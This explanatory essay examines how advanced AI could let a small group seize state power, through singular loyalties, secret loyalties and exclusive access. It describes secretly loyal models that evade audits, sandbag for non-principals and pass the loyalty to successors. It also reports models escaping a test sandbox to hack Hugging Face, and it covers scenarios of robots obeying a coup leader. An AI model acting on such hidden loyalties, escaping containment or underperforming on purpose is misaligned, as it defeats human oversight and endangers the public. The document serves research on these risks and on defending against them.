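# AI-Enabled Coups: How Advanced AI Could Let a Small Group Seize Power

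## What an AI-enabled coup is and why coups have needed many people

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group who rely on advanced AI for work that once needed many willing people. "Coup" here covers any illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group, whether by force, the threat of force, or the removal of legal checks that stood in the way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the idea. Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy, published the report in April 2025.

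Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. A third official carried out the order, but a public outcry followed when the White House announced the dismissal and the other two officials' departures that evening. The central argument is that if AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers, and would follow a plotter's orders, the plotter would no longer need anyone's consent.

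### Few to act, many to stand aside

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged fourteen earlier datasets, checked the entries against news archives, and counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since, but they have not stopped. The current version of the dataset has a provisional entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

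Two of their coding rules limit what we can learn about AI from these numbers. They left out self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes powers the constitution does not grant. They also required the plotters to belong to the state, so the head of an AI company who overthrew a government would not appear in the data.

Some coups have involved very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues take from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Ten soldiers can win only if the rest of the army does not fight them.

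Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, discussed how a minority of soldiers can win a coup in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing their own side and to end up with the winner, so each unit acts according to what it expects the other units to do. Before a coup, soldiers may dislike the government, but they obey it because they expect their colleagues to defend it. The plotters try to make them expect their colleagues to support the coup instead. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. The broadcast becomes more believable if nobody contradicts it. Another tactic is to summon the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can beat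 a majority this way as long as the members of the majority don't know how many they are.

A coup may need only a few people to act, but it needs many more to stand aside, and afterwards it needs most of the country to keep working. Some regimes have seized power and later lost it because they could not meet this last requirement. Davidson again cites Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. AI could supply the force that carries out the coup, keep other forces from intervening, and do the work of people who refuse to cooperate with the new rulers.

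Mature democracies rarely see coup attempts. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which Singh considers just as important. Few of them would therefore believe a plotter's broadcast. Coups tend to happen in states that mix elements of democracy and autocracy. Europe accounts for only 12 of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded.

Democracies have been less resistant to backsliding, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their power step by step, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moving legal powers to the executive. If the process is completed, the result is an executive coup, though it may be hard to say exactly when it happened. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Davidson and colleagues also list Hungary and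 Poland as relatively mature democracies that have backslid.

This route also needs people. Davidson told AXRP that a leader who wants to centralise power has to offer an ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind, and govern through officials with their own ethical standards. That rules out the most brazen moves, at least early on. AI systems that carried out instructions with fewer objections would weaken this constraint.

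### What the 2025 report assumes

Davidson and colleagues assess this risk and recommend ways to reduce it. They think heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Frontier AI projects are the companies or government programmes that develop the most capable AI systems. They make no claim about how many such people would want to seize power, but they think the most plausible plotter starts with a more modest aim and goes further when an opportunity appears. In their analysis, the danger comes from three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

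The AI in this argument surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking control of a state, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It can also do physical work through robots, including the work of soldiers. Much of the argument depends on this demanding assumption. If AI only helped a general's staff write plans faster, the general would depend on soldiers as much as before.

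On three other matters the authors say they need no strong assumptions.

The first is the number of leading AI projects. They consider the risk significantly higher if there is only one, because nobody outside it would have comparable systems to check its work. Even with several similar companies, an executive or senior official could exploit a position inside one of them.

Advanced AI could help someone take over an autocracy as well as a democracy, and an autocrat could use the techniques of backsliding to strengthen their existing power. However, the proposed safeguards are specific to democracies.

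The last is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. If researchers solve it, the systems could be aligned to one person and would be very useful for a coup. If researchers fail without noticing, and the systems only appear obedient while pursuing other goals, a plotter might still use them to hold power for a time, until the systems took it for themselves. If the systems are obviously unreliable, the paper concedes that a coup is less likely. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that fear of the AI turning on them could deter would-be plotters. The argument therefore holds even if we don't know whether alignment will be solved, but the size of the risk depends on how well alignment goes and on what people believe about it.

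### How large the AI workforce could be

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many human-equivalent workers a single AI company could run in 2030, to show how completely AI might replace human helpers. They measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs per second.

They begin with a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will by then have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the forecast assumes that 40% of this capacity does useful work:

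10⁸ × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ FLOP/s

The next step is to divide by the computation that one human brain performs. The calculation uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The result is the number of copies, provided that AI gets as much done per operation as the brain does. Finally, a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas the average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy does the work of almost five people.

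| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Copies of the AI | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The report gives a range of 1 million to 10 billion copies, doing the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. It considers the upper end more plausible because it takes recent AI progress as a sign that the lower estimates of the brain's computation are nearer the truth, and because it expects AI that does AI research to quickly find further savings in computation. Both are judgements, and the first matters a great deal because the entire ten-thousandfold spread in the table comes from not knowing how much computation a brain does.

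The calculation also assumes that the company uses all of its chips to run copies and none to train new models. It assumes that AI will reach expert level at the brain's efficiency by 2030, which is the point in dispute. Finally, it assumes that total output grows in proportion to the number of workers, but a billion strategists working on one plan would surely repeat each other's work most of the time.

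Even if the bottom row were right, one company would control five million tireless experts. By one estimate, about 20 million full-time-equivalent people do research and development worldwide, across all fields, so the company's AI workforce would be a quarter of that size. This would cast doubt on the claim that one project could outwork the whole world by orders of magnitude, but a plotter would still have far more skilled help than any plotter has had before. The argument depends more on how good the systems are and whom they obey than on whether there are billions of them.

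The copies also can't do physical work on their own, such as guarding a ministry or keeping power stations running during a general strike. The evidence that machines could replace people in this work is weaker. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. They acknowledge that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

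The April 2025 report stated that AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" before it notably raised the risk of a coup. Forecasts of when that might happen differed by decades. Several heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within about ten years, some of them much sooner, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave median dates between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. AI has advanced quickly since the report appeared, and by December 2026 the gap was narrower than its wording suggests. The most important milestone for the argument is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Davidson and colleagues expect this to speed up AI progress so much that the other dangerous capabilities might arrive at around the same time. 80,000 Hours allows that this feedback could be weak, or that skills such as persuasion could have a low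 ceiling, in which case perhaps no single developer would gain a lasting lead.

### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human labour and thought. Voting and consumer choice help, but much of the effect comes from this dependence, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, firms and governments come under pressure to use fewer people, and competitors displace those that hold back. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Eventually people cannot meaningfully influence what happens to them, although nobody planned it.

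Writers on AI risk usually contrast gradual disempowerment with a sudden takeover by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes this contrast, and so does *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios. A coup can also be slow, since backsliding can take many years. It differs from gradual disempowerment in that a person or group is behind it and gains the power that others lose. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require such a person or group, and much of the power may pass to AI systems.

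Rules about who may command military AI and inspections of AI systems for hidden loyalties are meant to stop a plotter, and would do little about a thousand firms each replacing staff for ordinary commercial reasons.

Yet both arguments start from the same observation, that the need for human cooperation has protected people, and the slower process could make the faster one easier. Davidson and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. Those citizens would be less able to resist a leader who tried to take power, because strikes put little pressure on a government that does not need the strikers' work.

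## Three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Even if AI replaced officials and soldiers, a small group would find it hard to take over a country if the systems refused illegal orders, as some people do, or if everyone had equally good systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask whom the systems would obey and who could use the best ones.

### Singular loyalties

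An AI system has a singular loyalty when it openly obeys one leader or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. This matters once AI can do the work of an institution's staff and the institution lets it. Davidson and colleagues don't expect such loyalty by default, because they expect pressure to make AI follow laws, rules and ethical norms, especially in the military and in government, where scrutiny will be heaviest. But they worry that ordinary pressures, such as the preference of chief executives and presidents for obedient staff, could outweigh it even if no leader is planning a coup.

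The paper gives three invented examples. In one, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, which might include giving the next generation of AI systems a secret loyalty.

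In the military example, tension with a rival power is rising and officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone is under pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order.

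In the government example, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, putting presidential directives first and making only minimal legal checks. The media protest and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts, under pressure, allow it. Nixon needed an official willing to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, but this president can replace the officials who resign with AI.

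It is hard to write a stricter rule about whom AI systems should obey, because we want them to respect laws, norms, instructions and morality, which often conflict and are all matters of degree. Whoever writes it must decide how much legal risk a system should accept, and what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. The system may also lack the facts to judge an order. Leaders have legitimate authority, so a system that refused them whenever it was in doubt would be much less useful. In a war, pandemic or natural disaster, a head of state might deploy AI under emergency powers before anyone had settled these questions.

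The main weakness of a singular loyalty as a route to power is that it is open, so legislators, judges and voters can see what is happening and object. In the government example they object but lose. The examples can't show how often they would lose in a real democracy, which is a political question.

### Can a dictator automate his subordinates?

Autocrats have especially strong reasons to want obedient machines. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, examined their prospects in "The AI Autocrat", which *Foreign Affairs* published on 1 October 2026. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) sets out the argument.

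A dictator needs police officers, censors, analysts and bureaucrats, but cannot trust any of them. The most capable are the most dangerous. A general who wins wars, for example, is also well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal people over capable ones, and as a result their states have governed badly and coped poorly with crises. Scholars of autocracy call this the loyalty-competence tradeoff.

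AI seems to offer two solutions, one of which is monitoring. A system can detect a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have their own interests. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

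The other is substitution. The head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The last two are a prediction and a plan, so they are better evidence of what rulers want than of what AI can do.

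Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that either method frees the ruler from depending on subordinates. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to check. The ruler has replaced many unreliable subordinates with a much smaller and less visible group, whom Gunitsky and Schneier call digital praetorians, after the guards who came to decide who ruled Rome. These engineers could choose which threats the ruler hears about and how they are presented. During a revolt, they could make a deal with the challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours. The Kremlin already treats such people with care. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, it gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

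Most autocracies can't build frontier AI and will have to rent it, which gives foreigners leverage over them. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the data centre planned for Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky adds that relying on foreigners may suit some rulers, since autocrats have long hired foreign guards to protect themselves from their own people.

Other scholars disagree about how much monitoring achieves. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out officials who have quietly protected democracy by delaying, leaking and refusing to cooperate. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, replies in effect that autocrats who detect disobedience still need henchmen to punish it, and those henchmen can shirk or defect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an April 2026 article in the *Journal of Democracy*,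 points out that any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the regime punishes loyal people and creates a backlash, and if it is high, the regime misses real threats. Suppose that 1,000 of a million officials are disloyal, and that a system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 disloyal officials and 9,990 loyal ones.

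These objections are strong against the AI of 2026, but they depend on people remaining necessary. Lian's point would lose its force if machines did the enforcing. Gunitsky says that AI will need engineers "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon run itself. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with the period after AI has taken over the work of AI engineers. A ruler's dependence on a few engineers also offers little protection to everyone else, because engineers who can covertly decide what a state's AI reports and whom it obeys could seize power themselves.

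### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon, Lamerton and co-authors, defines secret loyalties. A model has one if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an individual, such as an AI executive. Public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation might deal with an open loyalty, but a secret one is designed to escape them.

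Secret loyalties vary in how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. A model might favour its principal only after a particular password or signal, or it might look for opportunities in every conversation. Its actions can range from a single fixed one, such as adding a certain flaw to a piece of software, to whatever it judges would help the principal most.

The coup argument mainly concerns models that are broad on both dimensions and behave like capable spies, but the experimental evidence concerns narrow ones. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour a principal under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalty. Whether current methods could produce the broad kind is an open question.

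Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the work was technically demanding and many people took part in development. Automated AI research would remove both obstacles. Suppose a chief executive replaces most of the research staff with AI systems that openly obey the executive, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs and tests its successors and passes the loyalty on. When the company later sells models to the government, or uses them to develop military systems, the buyer tests a product whose loyalty was set several generations earlier. The executive needs to corrupt only a few systems at the start, because a whole AI workforce can descend from them.

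An official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also try this, but Davidson and colleagues consider executives the most likely culprits because they have so much power over their own companies.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay comparing secret loyalties with hidden goals that arise by accident, says that the plotter has to solve a version of the alignment problem. A plotter who fails could empower a model with some other goal. That risk should deter cautious plotters, but the essay says it probably wouldn't deter all plotters, since some might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence.

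A secretly loyal model also has to recognise its principal, whose wishes may change. Investigators can exploit the need for recognition by impersonating the principal and watching what the model does. Even when the model identifies its principal correctly, it is unclear whether loyalty means following the principal's instructions or pursuing what the model infers the principal really values, and the two could lead to different actions.

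The essay also suggests that fear of punishment could deter an attacker, though it can't stop a goal from emerging by accident. The punishment varies widely between attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that an insider who tampers with a model faces criminal prosecution, while a state faces only diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions. An executive who expects to control the government after a coup has less to fear from its prosecutors, if the plot stays hidden until it succeeds.

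A secretly loyal model has an easier task in one respect than a model with an alien goal of its own, because its principal is a person or organisation that can supply money, legal protection and authority. The model is also less likely to do something that would destroy everyone, because the principal has to survive and presumably has a family and some moral limits.

### Grok 4 and other possible cases

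In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. If so, Grok did not have a secret loyalty as Kwon, Lamerton and co-authors define it, because nobody deliberately instilled the tendency.

The case shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight without its maker telling the public. It doesn't show that Grok tried to advance Musk's interests. Ordinary users also noticed the tendency, so it was much less well hidden than one that could survive a military inspection.

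Accidental loyalties are less worrying than deliberate ones because nobody plans to use them. An executive who learned of one would be more likely to report it and have it corrected. But if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, they could make deliberate ones harder to identify, because an investigator who found that a model favoured its maker's chief executive could not be sure that anyone had intended it.

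The same uncertainty applies to a finding that Schneier highlighted on his blog in October 2026. The company Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app when the request mentioned a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. The gap disappeared when Hirundo altered the model. That places the cause inside the model, but doesn't show whether someone put it there or it came from the training data.

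### Exclusive access

Someone without loyal AI systems in the army or the ministries could still gain an advantage by having much better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow, with fewer projects at the frontier and fewer people in charge of each project's best systems.

Cost is one reason to expect fewer projects. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and they think data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Developing a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, which tends to favour a few large firms. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

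A government might also merge the projects, for security or to pool their computing power. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Others want public ownership because they distrust the companies. In August 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets rejected them. Public ownership might make the companies more accountable, but combining them would leave no independent rival to check what the merged project was doing.

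Automated AI research could widen the gaps between the projects that remain. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and automation makes its progress ten times faster, its lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The rival may speed up too and reach the same point three months later, but in the meantime the leader could use its more advanced systems to prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Outsiders would also fall further behind, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

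A responsible company would restrict access to its AI's most dangerous abilities. Few people would want the public, or even all employees, to have unlimited use of a system that can design weapons. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Today many researchers need the strongest models for their work. Once AI does that work, the company will no longer need the researchers, and perhaps only its leaders will still have access. They could also conceal how good their systems were. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

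Events in 2026 support some parts of this picture better than others. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws in software that only selected companies could use it, to repair their own products. That was a good reason to restrict access, but according to Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, the UK's AI Security Institute found by early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was about as capable. Anthropic's lead was brief, at least in this field, and a would-be plotter at either company would have faced a close competitor.

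The evidence for a gap between insiders and the public is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on hacking tasks with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Schneier recounts that the break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. So OpenAI had a model without guardrails that could break into a real company, and had it before the public could use even the restricted version. But many employees may have known about the test, which is very different from one executive secretly commanding such a model.

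Governments can also narrow access. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable model, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the models off for everyone. Gunitsky reports that they stayed off until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The order removed public access within days, though it did not put development under state control.

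### How the factors reinforce one another

Davidson and colleagues combine all three factors in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government creates Project Prometheus, which brings frontier AI development and computing power under one authority, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, broad powers. The project builds an AI system that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which gives him exclusive access to the best AI and a singularly loyal workforce.

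Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, but at first he has no plan to rule. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation of systems passes the loyalty to the next. Outside organisations test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, because Prometheus is far ahead of them. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

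Each factor in the story makes another easier to obtain. The openly loyal workforce carries out an order that human researchers might have refused or reported, and the project's lead keeps the result hidden. Davidson and colleagues also describe influences in other directions. A head of state with a superior AI adviser could ask it how to persuade the military to accept singularly loyal systems. Secretly loyal systems could create exclusive access by working at full strength for their principal while underperforming for everyone else, or by giving the principal's opponents bad advice.

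The scenario generously assumes that Prometheus has no serious rival, that the government never gives anyone outside the project access to comparable systems, and that the loyalty survives every generation intact. It also assumes that Reeves meets no effective resistance while he is replacing his researchers. That is probably the best time to stop him, because dozens of teams still know how the systems work and could refuse to continue or warn the government. Once they have gone, outside testers with weaker AI have to find the loyalty.

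## Routes to power and how likely they are

A plotter with loyal AI, or with better AI than anyone else, still has to use it to take control of a state. Davidson and colleagues describe four routes that use military AI and a more conventional one that doesn't require it.

### Four routes through military AI

Three of the four routes work only if the armed forces already rely widely on fully autonomous systems, meaning robots and drones that replace soldiers instead of assisting them. Automating part of the army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

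| Route | Risk factor behind it | Needs autonomous forces already in service? | Rule that should block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Singular loyalty | Yes | No one person commands enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalties in military systems | Secret loyalty | Yes | Several independent AI projects develop the systems |
| Hacking of military systems | Exclusive access to cyber capabilities | Yes | Defenders use the best cyber AI first, to secure critical systems |
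| Rapid, secret build-up of force | Exclusive access to weapons research | No | Governments closely oversee AI weapons development |

One route to a coup is a flawed command structure that makes autonomous military forces obey one person, who then orders them to seize power. Armies understand this danger, but the head of state is often their formal commander and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for whether an action is legal. To resist a coup, autonomous forces would have to judge orders themselves and sometimes refuse a general who insisted that an order was lawful. Many officers would hesitate to trust a machine with that decision, and a leader could use AI to write justifications that the machine would accept. Requiring several senior officers to approve an order, perhaps with a judicial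 veto, avoids part of the problem because people would decide whether to refuse. It also slows orders down, so leaders would be most tempted to drop the requirement during a war.

If the forces have a secret loyalty, the person giving the order can be outside the chain of command, and is most plausibly the head of the company that developed the AI. One supplier might be so far ahead that it provides the AI for most military systems and is the only organisation competent to inspect them. Buying from several suppliers would limit how many machines any one plotter could command, and the plotter would have to expect the other machines to resist. But this protection would be weak if the suppliers all used the same leading project's AI to write their software.

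A hacker could seize military systems without having authority over the forces or influence over their design. The attack would have to disable some systems and take over others at about the same time, which seems implausible against a military with many kinds of equipment. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI from a single project might design most of the equipment in a hurry and reuse the same software, so that a few flaws would leave most of it open to attack. In their example, a president and a few senior officials have kept the best cyber AI to themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the AI to take over the army's robots and imposes martial law. Defenders could use the same AI to fix the flaws before the robots entered service, but in this example the president decides who may use it.

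In the build-up route, a small group creates its own military force, so the route doesn't depend on what the army has bought. A head of state could abuse military procurement to create a personal guard, or a company could turn its industrial strength into military strength. In one example, a company has replaced all its employees with AI and raised trillions of dollars to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make drones, then uses the drones to overthrow the government. Factories need land, power and materials, so everything except the last step would happen in the open, and the government would have plenty of warning. However, a rule about weapons development would not apply during that time, because the company would be making only civilian robots.

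An army that refused to use autonomous forces would block the first three routes. Davidson and colleagues expect few armies to refuse, because AI would speed up weapons research so much that armies that refused would fear falling behind, and because officials could easily dismiss the risk of a coup as speculation.

### The conventional route

A leader already in office has less need for robot soldiers. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff. With enough AI labour, a tax authority that can audit only one return in a hundred could audit every donor to the opposition. Each audit might be lawful, and it would be hard to prove that the targets were chosen for political reasons. Cheap AI labour would also make mass surveillance easier. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned that AI systems loyal to the leader could replace officials in institutions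 that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

A leader with exclusive access to a large and expert AI workforce could also use it for political strategy. The AI could plan campaigns, spread targeted disinformation, choose allies, find legal loopholes, and work out how to dismantle checks on power while keeping an innocent explanation for each step. In the paper's example of an executive coup, the leader wins landslide victories, takes selected opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad. He uses the attack as a pretext for emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't clear how much better than people AI would be at strategy and persuasion, and the landslides in their example depend on AI being much better.

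AI could also help with a traditional military coup. In another of the paper's examples, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it. They then use it to tell all its users at once that the coup has broad support, much as plotters in earlier coups used captured radio stations.

Either kind of coup could become easier if a government got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, because it would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect those companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so a leader who no longer depended on ordinary taxpayers might depend on a few firms instead. AI could also cause job losses, sharper international rivalry, and new disputes, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Researchers have linked this kind of upheaval to coups and democratic backsliding.

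Rose Hadshar, one of the paper's three authors, described to 80,000 Hours how a few people could come to control a country without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, and voters who are getting rich choose whichever candidate offers them the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Hadshar said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a huge, fast AI workforce might bypass them.

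The opponents of such a leader would also have AI. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but argues that it also helps activists organise and resist, and makes corruption much harder to hide. This is a good reason to doubt that AI always favours the ruler, but it is a weaker reason where only the ruler has access to the best systems, because the activists' tools might then be years behind.

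### Maven and the Iran war

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives some idea of how close armed forces are to the autonomy that most of the military routes require. US commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It helps identify targets and suggests which unit should attack and with which weapons. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

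US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By the White House's count, they had hit more than 13,000 after 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could shorten some work from hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

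A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Officers had longer than that for each decision, since many worked in parallel and planners had chosen some of the targets in advance. But critics fear that this pace will make human approval a formality. People tend to put too much trust in a system that gives fast, confident answers, which researchers call automation bias.

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that US intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. According to a preliminary military assessment, the building had been included on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than the new technology. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran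 war* also gives outdated intelligence as the likely cause, and reports that a group of Democrats in Congress called for an investigation into whether the military had used Maven.

Overworked reviewers may be better at stopping a coup than at catching mistakes, because an officer can easily miss a school on an outdated map but would surely notice an order to attack the capital. People also still do the fighting when Maven is used. About 50,000 US service members were in and around the Middle East during the campaign, and a commander who turned against the government would need many of them to cooperate.

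Maven looks more like the shared AI adviser in the paper's example of a military coup. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, said that all US combatant commands, the military's top-level operational headquarters, have Maven and that it draws on something like 179 data feeds. Anyone who could falsify its picture of the battlefield might mislead much of the military at once. But officers can still telephone one another to ask who supports a coup, and they will keep that protection as long as they do not rely on Maven for political judgements.

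The United States is trying to build more autonomous weapons. Manson describes Goalkeeper, a drone that takes off from ships, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into weapons. She reports that automatic target recognition has not yet worked well on drones, partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to install on different models. Some in the military would accept more mistakes at sea, where civilian ships can leave the area, than in a city. Such weapons would be much harder to use in a coup, which would take place in a capital, among civilians and soldiers of the same army.

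### Steckler's objection

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing power by military force is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about rogue AI that acts for itself. Such an AI would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter armies, and find people careless enough to let it try. It could seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armies not to fight. Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all.

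Steckler's evidence is mostly about equipment. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its aircraft, ships and tanks, which are guarded and not connected to the internet. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Today's drones need people to launch them. The military is also slow to change. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

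The same obstacles would apply to human plotters. Neither a president's hackers nor a rogue AI's could hack a helicopter that is offline in a locked hangar. Slow procurement would also delay the routes that rely on a flawed command structure or secret loyalties, because both need large autonomous forces. A company trying to build its own army would face the same physical bottlenecks as an AI trying to build one.

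Other obstacles are lower for people than for an AI. A human plotter already has a motive. A head of state can openly order the army to buy autonomous weapons, without having to wait for someone to be careless. Successful plotters have always persuaded soldiers not to fight, and a general the soldiers know is more likely to succeed at this than an AI.

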